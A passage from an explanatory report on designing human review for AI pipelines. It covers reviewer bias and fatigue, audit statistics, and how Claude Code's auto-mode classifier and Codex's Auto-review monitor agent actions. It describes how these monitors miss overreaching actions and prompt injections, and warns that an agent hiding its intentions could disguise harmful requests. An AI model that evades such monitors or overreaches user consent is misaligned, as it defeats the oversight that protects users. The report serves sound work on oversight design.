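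| Two opposing arguments, each with its own verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that raised overall accuracy significantly, to 73.3%. The AI's full answer helped more when it was right but misled people when it was wrong, as it often is on low-confidence cases. Showing the AI's verdict alone did no clear harm, but adding something that made it more persuasive, such as an explanation or a confidence score, did.

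The opposing arguments in the last row amount to a one-turn debate, and raters may have ignored them. The arguments were twice as long as the next longest form of help, and the model had not been trained to argue both sides. The result is therefore weak evidence against the longer debates described earlier, but it shows what can happen when a reviewer gets too much to read.

When Jain and colleagues collected enough ratings to take majority votes, raters who saw the quotations were right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences. Using their verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest gave a combined accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when raters had no help. Some of that two-point gain probably came from practice, because many of these raters could have taken part in the earlier rounds.

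In a later round, practice helped raters more than the assistance. Individual raters working alone were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. The quotations no longer helped them measurably, and the AI's full answer with its confidence score made them less accurate. The insurer's reviewers do this work every day, so they are more like the practised raters. The insurer should test any new display on them and repeat the test every few months, since assistance that helps new reviewers may make experienced ones less accurate.

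Xu and colleagues tried a different display on the questions where their AI was least confident. People saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. The accuracy of individual answers rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from people adopting answers the AI already had right, which a pipeline could get without reviewers.

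People also tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. If the insurer shows both verifiers' positions, it should randomise which one comes first. The display helped most when it gave people something specific to check in a long text, and least on tedious questions, where people accepted wrong suggestions to save effort.

Xu and colleagues also had the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones and pass the uncertain ones to people. This helped with long documents but failed completely on the questions about deception. For example, when given a conversation about gardening, the AI asked people about gardening and never asked whether one of the speakers was behaving suspiciously. An insurer that breaks a claim into small checks for its reviewers should still include a check of whether the letter is right.

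### When checking makes people surer of a wrong answer

Giving reviewers more time to investigate may not correct their deference to the AI. In the main study in *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they recorded a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right.

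After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their comments show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Many treated finding no contrary evidence as support for the answer. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose less when it was wrong, so the research had some value. But after about 16 hours of it each, they were right about 74% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4 alone.

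Half of the participants also had research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer, but they did no better than the others. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. A model that has overlooked something may also fail to suggest questions that would help a person find it.

A smaller study in the longer version of *Confirmation bias* offers some support for showing people both sides. Participants who read the AI's arguments for both answers before chatting with it were more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong than those who only chatted. Overall, though, neither group was more accurate than the AI.

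The insurer's reviewers know their field, unlike most of these participants, so they should be harder to mislead, but they could still make the same kind of mistake. If a draft says that a burst pipe is covered, a reviewer checking it will find the clause that covers burst pipes and may stop there, missing the exclusion for empty homes on another page. The insurer should ask reviewers to look for reasons the draft might be wrong, and its software should show the exclusions next to the clause that the draft cites.

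### Skill loss and the case for fewer escalations

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewers face a deeper problem than fatigue, because "oversight degrades the overseer". People who mostly approve an AI system's work get less practice at doing that work, and they lose the knowledge they need to spot its mistakes. The argument extends a point that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about factory automation in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over on the rare occasions when that is necessary.

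Some evidence from medicine suggests that people can lose skills when they rely on AI. Communications of the ACM describes a 2025 study of endoscopists who routinely used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous lesions was 22.4%, down from 28.4% before they began using AI. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2026) followed cancer specialists for a year and report in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* that AI improved their performance but eroded their underlying expertise. Neither study looked at people whose main job was to review AI decisions, so it is uncertain how quickly an insurance reviewer would lose her skills.

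The harm could also spread through training. If the insurer trains its verifiers on reviewers' verdicts, a tired reviewer's approval counts as evidence that the letter was good. Mitchell and colleagues warn that models could then learn to write confident, easy-to-read summaries that tired reviewers accept.

Others think the remedy is to choose more carefully which cases reviewers see. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to people. The simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* shows how this could help. It assumes that a reviewer is perfectly reliable for a fixed number of cases, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to 20%. If the reviewer can handle 25 cases before tiring, escalating all 125 actions in the test lets 57% of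 the dangerous ones through, while escalating 64% of the actions reduces that to 42%.

The simulation assumes the fatigue it is meant to guard against. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, which was far from true of Anthropic's testers. Shorter sessions alone might have raised their catch rate from 5% to 17%, which is still very low. The simulation also leaves out a second effect of better case selection, which is that reviewers have more reason to read closely when a larger share of their cases have something wrong. This may well be the larger benefit, although none of these studies measured it.

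Selecting which cases reviewers see does less to maintain their skill. The insurer's reviewers would see only difficult letters and might forget what an ordinary one looks like. But the raters in Jain and colleagues' study got better with practice, so reviewing doesn't always wear people down. Those raters had to research each sentence themselves, while people who click through permission prompts do almost none of the work. How much of the work reviewers do themselves probably matters more than how many cases they see. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. If each of the insurer's five reviewers wrote one reply a day from scratch, at 12 minutes each, it would take an hour of the team's time. At the current rate of 0.67 units of loss for each minute taken from review, that would add 40 units of loss a day.

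### Rules for the insurer's review team

For a short letter, the reviewer should read the draft and the policy and record a verdict before she sees what the verifiers decided. Mitchell and colleagues favour this rule because it keeps the AI's answer from anchoring hers, and the record shows when she changed her mind. The rule won't work if her first verdict is a guess. The participants in *Confirmation bias* also gave an opinion first, but on average it was barely better than a coin toss, so they had little reason to defend it. On a long claim, the software should first show her the passages the verifiers cite, without their verdicts. She can then record a provisional view before reading any critique.

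The insurer should also ask its reviewers fewer, broader questions. For example, it could send the disputes over what "empty" means to one person as a single question, with the letters attached. This kind of batch works when one answer settles every case. Batching unrelated letters under one approve button would bring back the problem of rare errors, because the reviewer would have to spot one bad letter among dozens of good ones.

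Each request should state what will happen if the reviewer approves it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 31 reports in which the approval prompt gave users too little information, usually because it showed a command instead of its effect. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Similarly, the fourth paragraph of a polite letter could commit the insurer to paying $9,000, so the amount should appear at the top of the screen.

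Under the current plan, each reviewer handles 42 cases a day: 18 high-stakes disputes, 18 medium-stakes disputes and six audits. Anthropic's finding that its testers did worst after 50 prompts is little help in judging this workload, because glancing at a command is so different from a six-minute review. The insurer needs to measure how its own reviewers' accuracy changes over the day. In the meantime, it can schedule high-stakes disputes at the start of the day and after breaks, if the customers can wait.

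Longer breaks might reduce the total loss. An extra half hour for each reviewer would take 150 minutes from the review budget, enough to settle 25 medium-stakes disputes and avert 100 units of loss. The 90 high-stakes disputes have 9,000 units at stake, so the breaks would more than make up for that if they raised accuracy on those disputes by just over one percentage point.

Planted test cases are letters with known errors that the insurer slips into the queue and removes before they reach a customer. They make errors more common among the agreed letters and show whether reviewers still catch them. Reviewing ten a day would take 60 minutes and cost 40 units. After a month of 20 working days, the insurer would have 200 results. If half came from the morning and half from the afternoon, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% in the morning to 75% in the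 afternoon. It couldn't reliably detect a fall to 85%, and it would have only 40 results for each reviewer, too few to judge anyone individually. The planted errors must resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss a test case a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure of attention loses its value once people work to satisfy it. A reviewer who fears for her job may reject every letter that looks slightly odd. The same caution applies to tracking review times and to Yu and colleagues' proposal that a coworker check any long run of approvals. It is safer to use the results to plan schedules than to set pay.

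Adding a second reviewer takes more reviewer time than any other safeguard. It probably improves accuracy, since majority votes were more accurate than single raters in most of these experiments. Suppose two of the insurer's reviewers decide a case separately, a third settles any disagreement, and their errors are independent. Accuracy on a dispute would then rise from 90% to 97.2%. For a high-stakes dispute, this would take an average of 14 extra minutes and avert 7.2 units of loss, or 0.51 units a minute. Spending the same time on medium-stakes disputes averts more loss, 0.67 units a minute.

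By this measure, a second review is worthwhile only when the loss from a mistake would exceed about 130 units, more than the 100 assumed for a typical high-stakes letter. The threshold is higher if reviewers with the same training make the same mistakes. The insurer should therefore keep second reviews for its most serious cases, such as refusing to rebuild a family's house, and the second reviewer should decide without seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

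## Auditing the cases no person saw

Even careful reviewers can correct only the cases they see. Under the insurer's plan, they settle 180 disputes a day and read an audit sample of 30 outputs, chosen at random regardless of what the verifiers said. No person reviews the other 9,790 outputs.

### What escalated cases leave out

If the insurer had enough reviewers for all 570 disputes and they never made a mistake, they would find each verifier wrong on 285 of them, for an apparent error rate of 2.85%. The true rate is 5%, because each verifier also makes the 215 shared errors, which nobody labels.

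Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The data for judging a decision system come from the system itself, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. A similar problem in medicine is called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. If doctors order a definitive test only when a cheap test's result looks suspicious, they never find out how many patients the cheap test missed.

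Analysts usually correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it contains too few of. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such methods often fail here, even when the data record everything that influenced the selection. They would fail on the insurer's disputes because these include no cases on which the verifiers agree, so there are no such cases to give more weight to.

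Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, report an extreme example from their own company's product, an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one test batch, but people who read the full transcripts confirmed 23 defects. A team that reviewed only failed conversations would have missed all of them. Part of the cause was that the gate never used the notes from the model that judged quality. In a set of 220 conversations, that model noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed a conversation only for a crash, a missing reply or a broken hard-coded rule.

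Retraining can widen the gap. If the insurer trains its verifiers only on settled disputes, the training data contains no examples of the errors they share. If it adds the agreed outputs and treats them as correct, both verifiers learn to repeat those errors from 215 wrong labels a day.

### What a random audit can show

An audit gives every agreed output the same chance of being read, so the share of errors in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in the whole. Software should draw the sample, because a reviewer who picks her own cases will tend to pick interesting ones. Hiding the verifiers' verdicts from the reviewer at first matters here too. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that showing the AI judge's verdict on its labelling form pulls labellers towards that verdict.

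If an audit of *n* cases finds no errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because, at an error rate of *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A day of 30 audits with no errors found therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 10%. At the true rate of 2.3% (215 errors in 9,430 agreed outputs), the audits would find no errors on half of all days.

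Over ten days, 300 audits of agreed outputs should find about seven errors. That is a rate of 2.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 4.7%, or roughly 90 to 450 shared errors a day. If the verifiers' errors were independent, the rate would be 0.28%, the audit would probably find one error or none, and the chance of finding seven or more would be below one in 30,000. Ten days of audits are therefore enough to show that the verifiers' errors are correlated, but not to estimate the rate precisely. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point either way would take about 860 audits, or 29 days.

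No person reads the 390 disputes that the pipeline settles by default either, and they can't be assessed from the agreed outputs. Reviewing five of these disputes at random each day would take 30 minutes and show whether the defaults are wrong as often as the insurer assumes.

### When the auditor is wrong

These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every error and never report a false one. If they are wrong on 10% of audited cases, the share they report is:

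0.9 × 2.3% + 0.1 × 97.7% = 11.8%

Ten days of audits would then produce about 35 reported errors, but 29 of those letters would be correct. With independent verifiers, the reported rate would be 10.2%. An eightfold difference in the true rate would change the reported rate by less than two percentage points, and 300 audits are too few to detect a difference that small.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical tests. It uses the reviewer's sensitivity, which is the share of wrong outputs that she reports as wrong, and her specificity, which is the share of correct outputs that she passes:

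true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the checker's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, a reported rate of 11.8% gives a corrected rate of (0.118 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 2.3%. But dividing by 0.8 also enlarges the sampling error, which the false reports had already increased. After 300 audits, the margin of error is 4.6 points, so the interval runs from zero to almost 7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the checker does little better than chance.

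The insurer also has to know its reviewers' specificity very accurately. If it assumes 90% and the real figure is 91%, the corrected rate comes out at 1.1% instead of 2.3%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the example of a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The correction reduced the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, mostly because the specificity estimate came from only 32 uninfected people. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labels for estimating specificity on its film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates there were negative.

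Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same correction to AI judges. They use a small pilot to decide how many right and wrong cases people should label when measuring a judge's accuracy. The insurer should have people label about 43 correct letters for each wrong one, because nearly all the letters it audits are correct.

### A second look at reported errors

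A less time-consuming solution is to send each reported error to a second reviewer and count it only if she agrees. With 35 reports in ten days, this takes about 21 minutes a day. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, sensitivity drops to 81% because both have to spot the error, but specificity rises to 99%. The table shows the margin after ten days.

| Audit method | Margin either way |
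|---|---|
| One reviewer who is never wrong | 1.7 points |
| One reviewer who is right 90% of the time, accuracy known exactly | 4.6 points |
| The same reviewer, specificity estimated from 200 correct letters | 6.8 points |
| Second review of reported errors, both reviewers right 90% of the time, accuracy known exactly | 2.3 points |

The second review halves the margin, while spending the same 21 minutes on more first reviews would shrink it by only 5%. These margins use a simple normal approximation. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* warns that Rogan and Gladen's interval, which relies on the same approximation, performs poorly. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version that the insurer could copy.

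The insurer should mix some letters that the first reviewer passed into the second reviewer's cases, so that she can't assume every case has already failed once. Her review won't help if both reviewers misread the same clause, so specialists should settle the reports where that seems likely.

Errors that the first reviewer misses never reach the second. People tend to overlook rare errors, so sensitivity in audits may be well below 90%. The planted test letters described earlier can measure it.

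### Auditing risky cases more often

The insurer can learn more from 300 audits if it has some idea where the errors are. Suppose it marks a tenth of the agreed outputs as risky because they involve unusual policies or low confidence, and that these 943 outputs contain 129 of the 215 shared errors. The error rate is then 13.7% among risky outputs and 1.0% among routine ones. If the insurer audits 150 of each over ten days, it will find about 22 errors. The raw rate of 22 in 300, or 7.3%, is far too high, so each group has to count in proportion to its real size:

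0.1 × 13.7% + 0.9 × 1.0% = 2.3%

The next table compares ways to divide the 300 audits, assuming that reviewers' verdicts are correct.

| Risky audits | Routine audits | Errors found | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (simple random sample) | 270 | 7 | 1.7 points |
| 83 | 217 | 14 | 1.4 points |
| 150 | 150 | 22 | 1.5 points |
| 290 | 10 | 40 | 5.6 points |

The second row has the smallest margin. Its rule comes from *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024), which proves that the best probability of checking a case is proportional to the expected size of the model's error on it. The even split is almost as precise and finds more errors for the insurer to study, so it is probably the better choice.

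In the last row, the insurer trusts its risk score too much and audits only ten routine cases, so a single error among them would move the estimate by nine points. Zrnic and Candès guard against this by mixing the risk-based rule with plain random sampling, so that every case keeps a reasonable chance of selection. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) confirms that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates noisy and the intervals wide.

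The same idea can correct the training data. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) describes a method that requests each label with a known probability and reweights the labels to compensate. With enough data, training then converges on the best model of its type. In the even split, reviewers read one routine output in 566, so each one they read would count 566 times in training. The low-stakes disputes have no chance of review under the current plan, and no weight can correct for that, so the insurer would have to review a few at random. Large weights are also risky, because one mislabelled routine letter would count 566 times.

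### Combining audits with a model's predictions

Prediction-powered inference uses a model's guesses about all the cases and a few human labels to correct them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for scientific data such as predicted protein structures. To estimate an error rate, a model first guesses which outputs are wrong. The estimate is:

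share flagged among all outputs − (share flagged among audited outputs − share of audited outputs that are wrong)

The part in brackets is how much the model overcounts. People measure this on a random sample, so the estimate is right on average even if the model is inaccurate.

The insurer could use the third verifier considered earlier, which has a 5% error rate and makes errors that correlate with the others' at 0.4. It would object to 285 of the 9,430 agreed outputs, or 3.0%. Suppose that over ten days it objects to 11 of the 300 audited outputs (3.7%) and that reviewers confirm eight errors (2.7%). The audit alone gives an estimate of 2.7%. But the sample contained more flagged outputs than usual, and the new estimate allows for this:

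3.0% − (3.7% − 2.7%) = 2.0%

The 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(*V*₁/*n* + *V*₂/*N*)

Here *n* is the number of audited outputs and *N* is the total number of outputs. *V*₁ is the variance of the difference between the model's guess and the truth, and *V*₂ is the variance of the guesses. When *N* is large, the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on *V*₁ for a given *n*, so the method helps only if the model's guesses are close to the truth.

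For this insurer, the third verifier's predictions aren't close enough. Only about 88 of its 285 objections would be real shared errors, and it would miss another 127. It would be wrong about roughly 324 outputs, more than the 215 that contain shared errors, so the margin would grow from 1.7 to 2.1 points. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the predictions an adjustable weight, which can fall to zero when they are useless. Here the best weight is about 0.29, and the estimate becomes 2.5%. The gain in precision is small, equivalent to about 38 extra audits, but worthwhile if the model is cheap to run.

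A model that caught 80% of the shared errors and wrongly flagged only 0.2% of correct outputs would reduce the number of audits needed by about 70%. But a model that good would be more useful as a verifier, because the insurer could send the model's objections straight to reviewers, and about nine in ten would be correct.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove more generally that corrections of this kind can't reduce the human labels needed by more than half when the judging model is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Savings can be much larger where predictions are good. Zrnic and Candès report cutting the labels needed by over 80% in one of their experiments on survey, census and protein data.

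The method has two conditions that an insurer could easily break. First, the model must not have trained on the audit labels used to correct it. If labels are too scarce to keep separate, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a version that uses the same labels to train the model and to correct it. Second, the human labels must be correct, because the method treats them as the truth. A 10% reviewer error rate would carry into the estimate, so the insurer should use confirmed errors instead of first reports.

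### What to track and when to change a threshold

Five measures cover most of what the insurer needs to watch. The overturn rate is the share of reviewed disputes in which the reviewer reverses the verdict the pipeline would otherwise have followed. Reviewer agreement is how often two people reach the same verdict when they decide the same case separately.

| Measure | Expected now | Warning sign | Response |
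|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-error rate | 2.3% of agreed outputs | 11 or more confirmed errors in 300 audits | Raise the confidence threshold for the kinds of letter affected |
| Overturn rate | 50% of disputes | A fall towards 20% | Settle more of these disputes automatically, if reviewers still catch planted errors |
| Reviewer agreement | 82% | A fall towards 70% | Clarify the rules, and escalate fewer of the cases reviewers can't decide reliably |
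| Queue age | Nearly all cases decided in time to cancel a payment | More cases miss that deadline | Escalate only disputes with more at stake, unless the verifiers have become less accurate |
| Share of disputes settled by default | 68% | A lasting rise | Review the defaults and the ranking, then add reviewers |

If a reviewer is right 90% of the time, an overturn rate of 20% implies that the pipeline's own verdict would be right 87.5% of the time, so the reviewer would add little. But the rate also falls when tired reviewers approve whatever they see. The planted letters help show whether a low rate comes from an accurate pipeline or from tired reviewers. Two reviewers with 90% accuracy and independent errors would agree 82% of the time. At 80% accuracy, they would agree 68% of the time.

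The warning level of 11 is based on the assumptions that reviewers catch 90% of errors and specialists settle every report correctly. Ten days would then normally produce about six confirmed errors, and chance alone would produce 11 or more in about 5% of ten-day periods, or roughly once a year. If each verifier's error rate doubled to 10%, the first full ten days would trigger the warning about 82% of the time.

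Smaller changes are harder to catch. If the correlation between the verifiers' errors rose from 0.4 to 0.6, shared errors would increase from 215 to 310 a day, but ten days of audits would trigger the warning only about a quarter of the time. The size of the queue wouldn't reveal the problem either, because disputes would fall from 570 to 380 a day. The insurer should also compare audit results over several months.

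Checking for a warning every day instead of every ten days would make a false alarm more likely. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) designed a test that limits the chance of a false alarm however often the results are checked. It raises an alarm only when a cautious low estimate of the average error rate since monitoring began exceeds a cautious high estimate of the original rate by more than an agreed tolerance. Model predictions supplement the human labels, and the limit on false alarms holds even if the predictions are poor. Because the test averages over the whole period, it responds slowly to late changes. If the shared-error rate jumped from 2.3% to 5.2% after 100 days, the average would be only about 2.6% ten days later.

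Signals that need no labels, such as a sudden change in the number of disputes, arrive sooner. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that these signals can suggest a change in performance but can't measure its size. The insurer could respond to such a signal by doubling its audits for a week, which would add another 120 units of loss a day. Once it changes a threshold, it should start a new audit count, because the mix of outputs that escape review will have changed.

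## Escalation pipelines in operation

Companies and hospitals already run pipelines that involve the same choices as the invented insurer's. Two of the five in this table check what coding agents do. The others check new code, mathematical statements and breast scans.

| Pipeline | What brings in a person | Who decides | What happens otherwise | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | The agent asks, or a classifier blocks it repeatedly | The user | Actions run if the classifier allows them | Anthropic's tests and usage data |
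| Codex's Auto-review | The agent finds no safe route, or a reviewer model denies it repeatedly | The user | Actions run if the reviewer model approves them | OpenAI's tests and usage data |
| Anthropic's code review | A medium or high risk rating | One or two colleagues | Low-risk changes merge once automated checks pass | Before-and-after figures |
| Formalised mathematics | A failed check with no simple fix | A mathematician | The statement stays unverified | Tests on labelled statements |
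| Breast screening in the MASAI trial | Every scan gets one reader, and a high AI risk score adds a second | Radiologists | No scan goes unread | Randomised trial |

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the system treats actions in three ways:

- Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these actions run without a check. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
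- Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because version control lets the user review and undo them.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier has two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding.

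| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage would flag 850 and the second would release 810 of them. Users would probably turn the tool off without the second stage, but that stage also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's shared history.

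In this design, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. Otherwise the agent would be like a consultant arguing for one side with nobody to answer it. Putting the explanations and tool results back made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Removing the user's messages as well made it miss fewer dangers, but also made it block things that users had plainly asked for. By August 2026, Anthropic had also given the classifier some facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

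When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, return the session to manual approval. If no user is present, the program stops. Some actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside site, are hard denials, which the classifier should never approve even if the user asks. To carry out one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

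False alarms alone should rarely trigger these limits. If they were independent, 20 false alarms would take an average of 5,000 checks to accumulate. A session that reaches a limit more likely has an agent that keeps trying something dangerous or a rule that keeps rejecting something harmless. The limits don't help with actions that the classifier allows. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that made three would succeed at least once 43% of the time, and the successful attempts would not be escalated to a person.

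### Harm in manual and auto mode sessions

Besides the tester study, Anthropic compared real sessions with manual approval to those in auto mode, using data from May and June 2026. It included only sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at the level of deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

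These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode ones. Serious harm would appear in 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look worse. The ranking reverses whenever the system flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

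People also choose which mode to use. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the payroll company Gusto describes leaving auto mode when he works on live infrastructure so that he can check each action by hand. If others do the same, manual sessions include more of the work in which serious harm is possible. Session length probably has the opposite effect, because the agent works about nine times longer between interruptions under auto mode and has more time to do damage.

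As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, so users in "manual" mode may never have been asked to approve some of the harmful actions. The comparison is still evidence that ordinary manual approval lets serious harm through. To find out which mode is safer, Anthropic would need to randomly assign users to a mode and grade a random sample of all their sessions.

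Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files and edit the project but has limited access to anything else. When it needs to do something outside, it asks for approval. Auto-review sends that request to a second model instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

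- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 went to the reviewer model, which approved 713 and denied seven.
- After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

Users therefore made three decisions instead of 720. Before Anthropic released auto mode, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro had started prototyping a stand-in for it. Vorwerck recounts that a small model in the prototype approved about 90% of pending actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. That is much closer to the insurer's pipeline, and it sends people a far larger share than OpenAI's 0.4% of reviewed requests.

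According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer gets the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts. This gives it more context than Anthropic's classifier has, but also more text that could mislead it. In OpenAI's attack tests, the reviewer approved some commands it shouldn't have.

In the version OpenAI documented in May 2026, three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can then approve a single retry of one denied action. The reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

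In synthetic tests by Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of the main kinds of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic's auto mode caught 83% of overreaching actions, but that figure comes from real incidents, which may be harder to recognise. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. Some of its denials may have been correct, because users often approve requests without looking closely.

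OpenAI monitors denials, delays and user overrides in production. These measure how much friction the reviewer causes, but would not reveal a dangerous action that it approved. The reviewer also doesn't see actions inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent. A random audit of the reviewer's approvals would catch some of the dangerous actions it approved. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* also describes fixed limits, set by a network policy that blocks some sites outright and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

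Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test both products by running 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times on each model. With Auto-review, 5.83% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, down from 19.03% when the model had full access and no reviewer. None succeeded against the three Claude models with auto mode. But Anthropic also reports that only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models without auto mode, so the classifier had very few attacks to stop. The test is therefore better evidence that Auto-review works than that auto mode does. It also used attacks developed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

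### Code review by level of risk

Both tools make decisions while an agent is working. Anthropic's Claude Code team also has to decide which finished changes a colleague should read. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes the aim as the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or reverts, which undo changes after they have merged. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author.

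A Japanese summary of that post, @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, sets out the rules. Several agents search each change for bugs, and other agents vote on whether each reported bug is real. Any bug that survives the vote blocks the change until someone fixes it or gives a reason for dismissing it. A classifier then sets the level of human review:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features | None, if the automated checks pass |
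| Medium | Ordinary product changes, the automatic updater, system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code | Two |

A second classifier can still send a change to a human reviewer after the first has rated it low risk, and changes to some parts of the code always require human review. This gives the team some protection when the first classifier underestimates the risk, although both classifiers may make the same mistakes.

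Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled and the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would still have risen by 20%. The figures also have no comparison group, and people may notice fewer faults when they read less code. The team rightly tracks human approvals, comments and waiting time alongside reverts and incidents. It reasons that if reverts and incidents rise, the human work has only moved elsewhere.

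Automated review can also waste effort. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. A limit like auto mode's would have stopped it much sooner. False alarms are another problem. In December 2025, OpenAI explained that developers bypass a code reviewer that is slow or noisy, so it had accepted one that finds somewhat fewer bugs.

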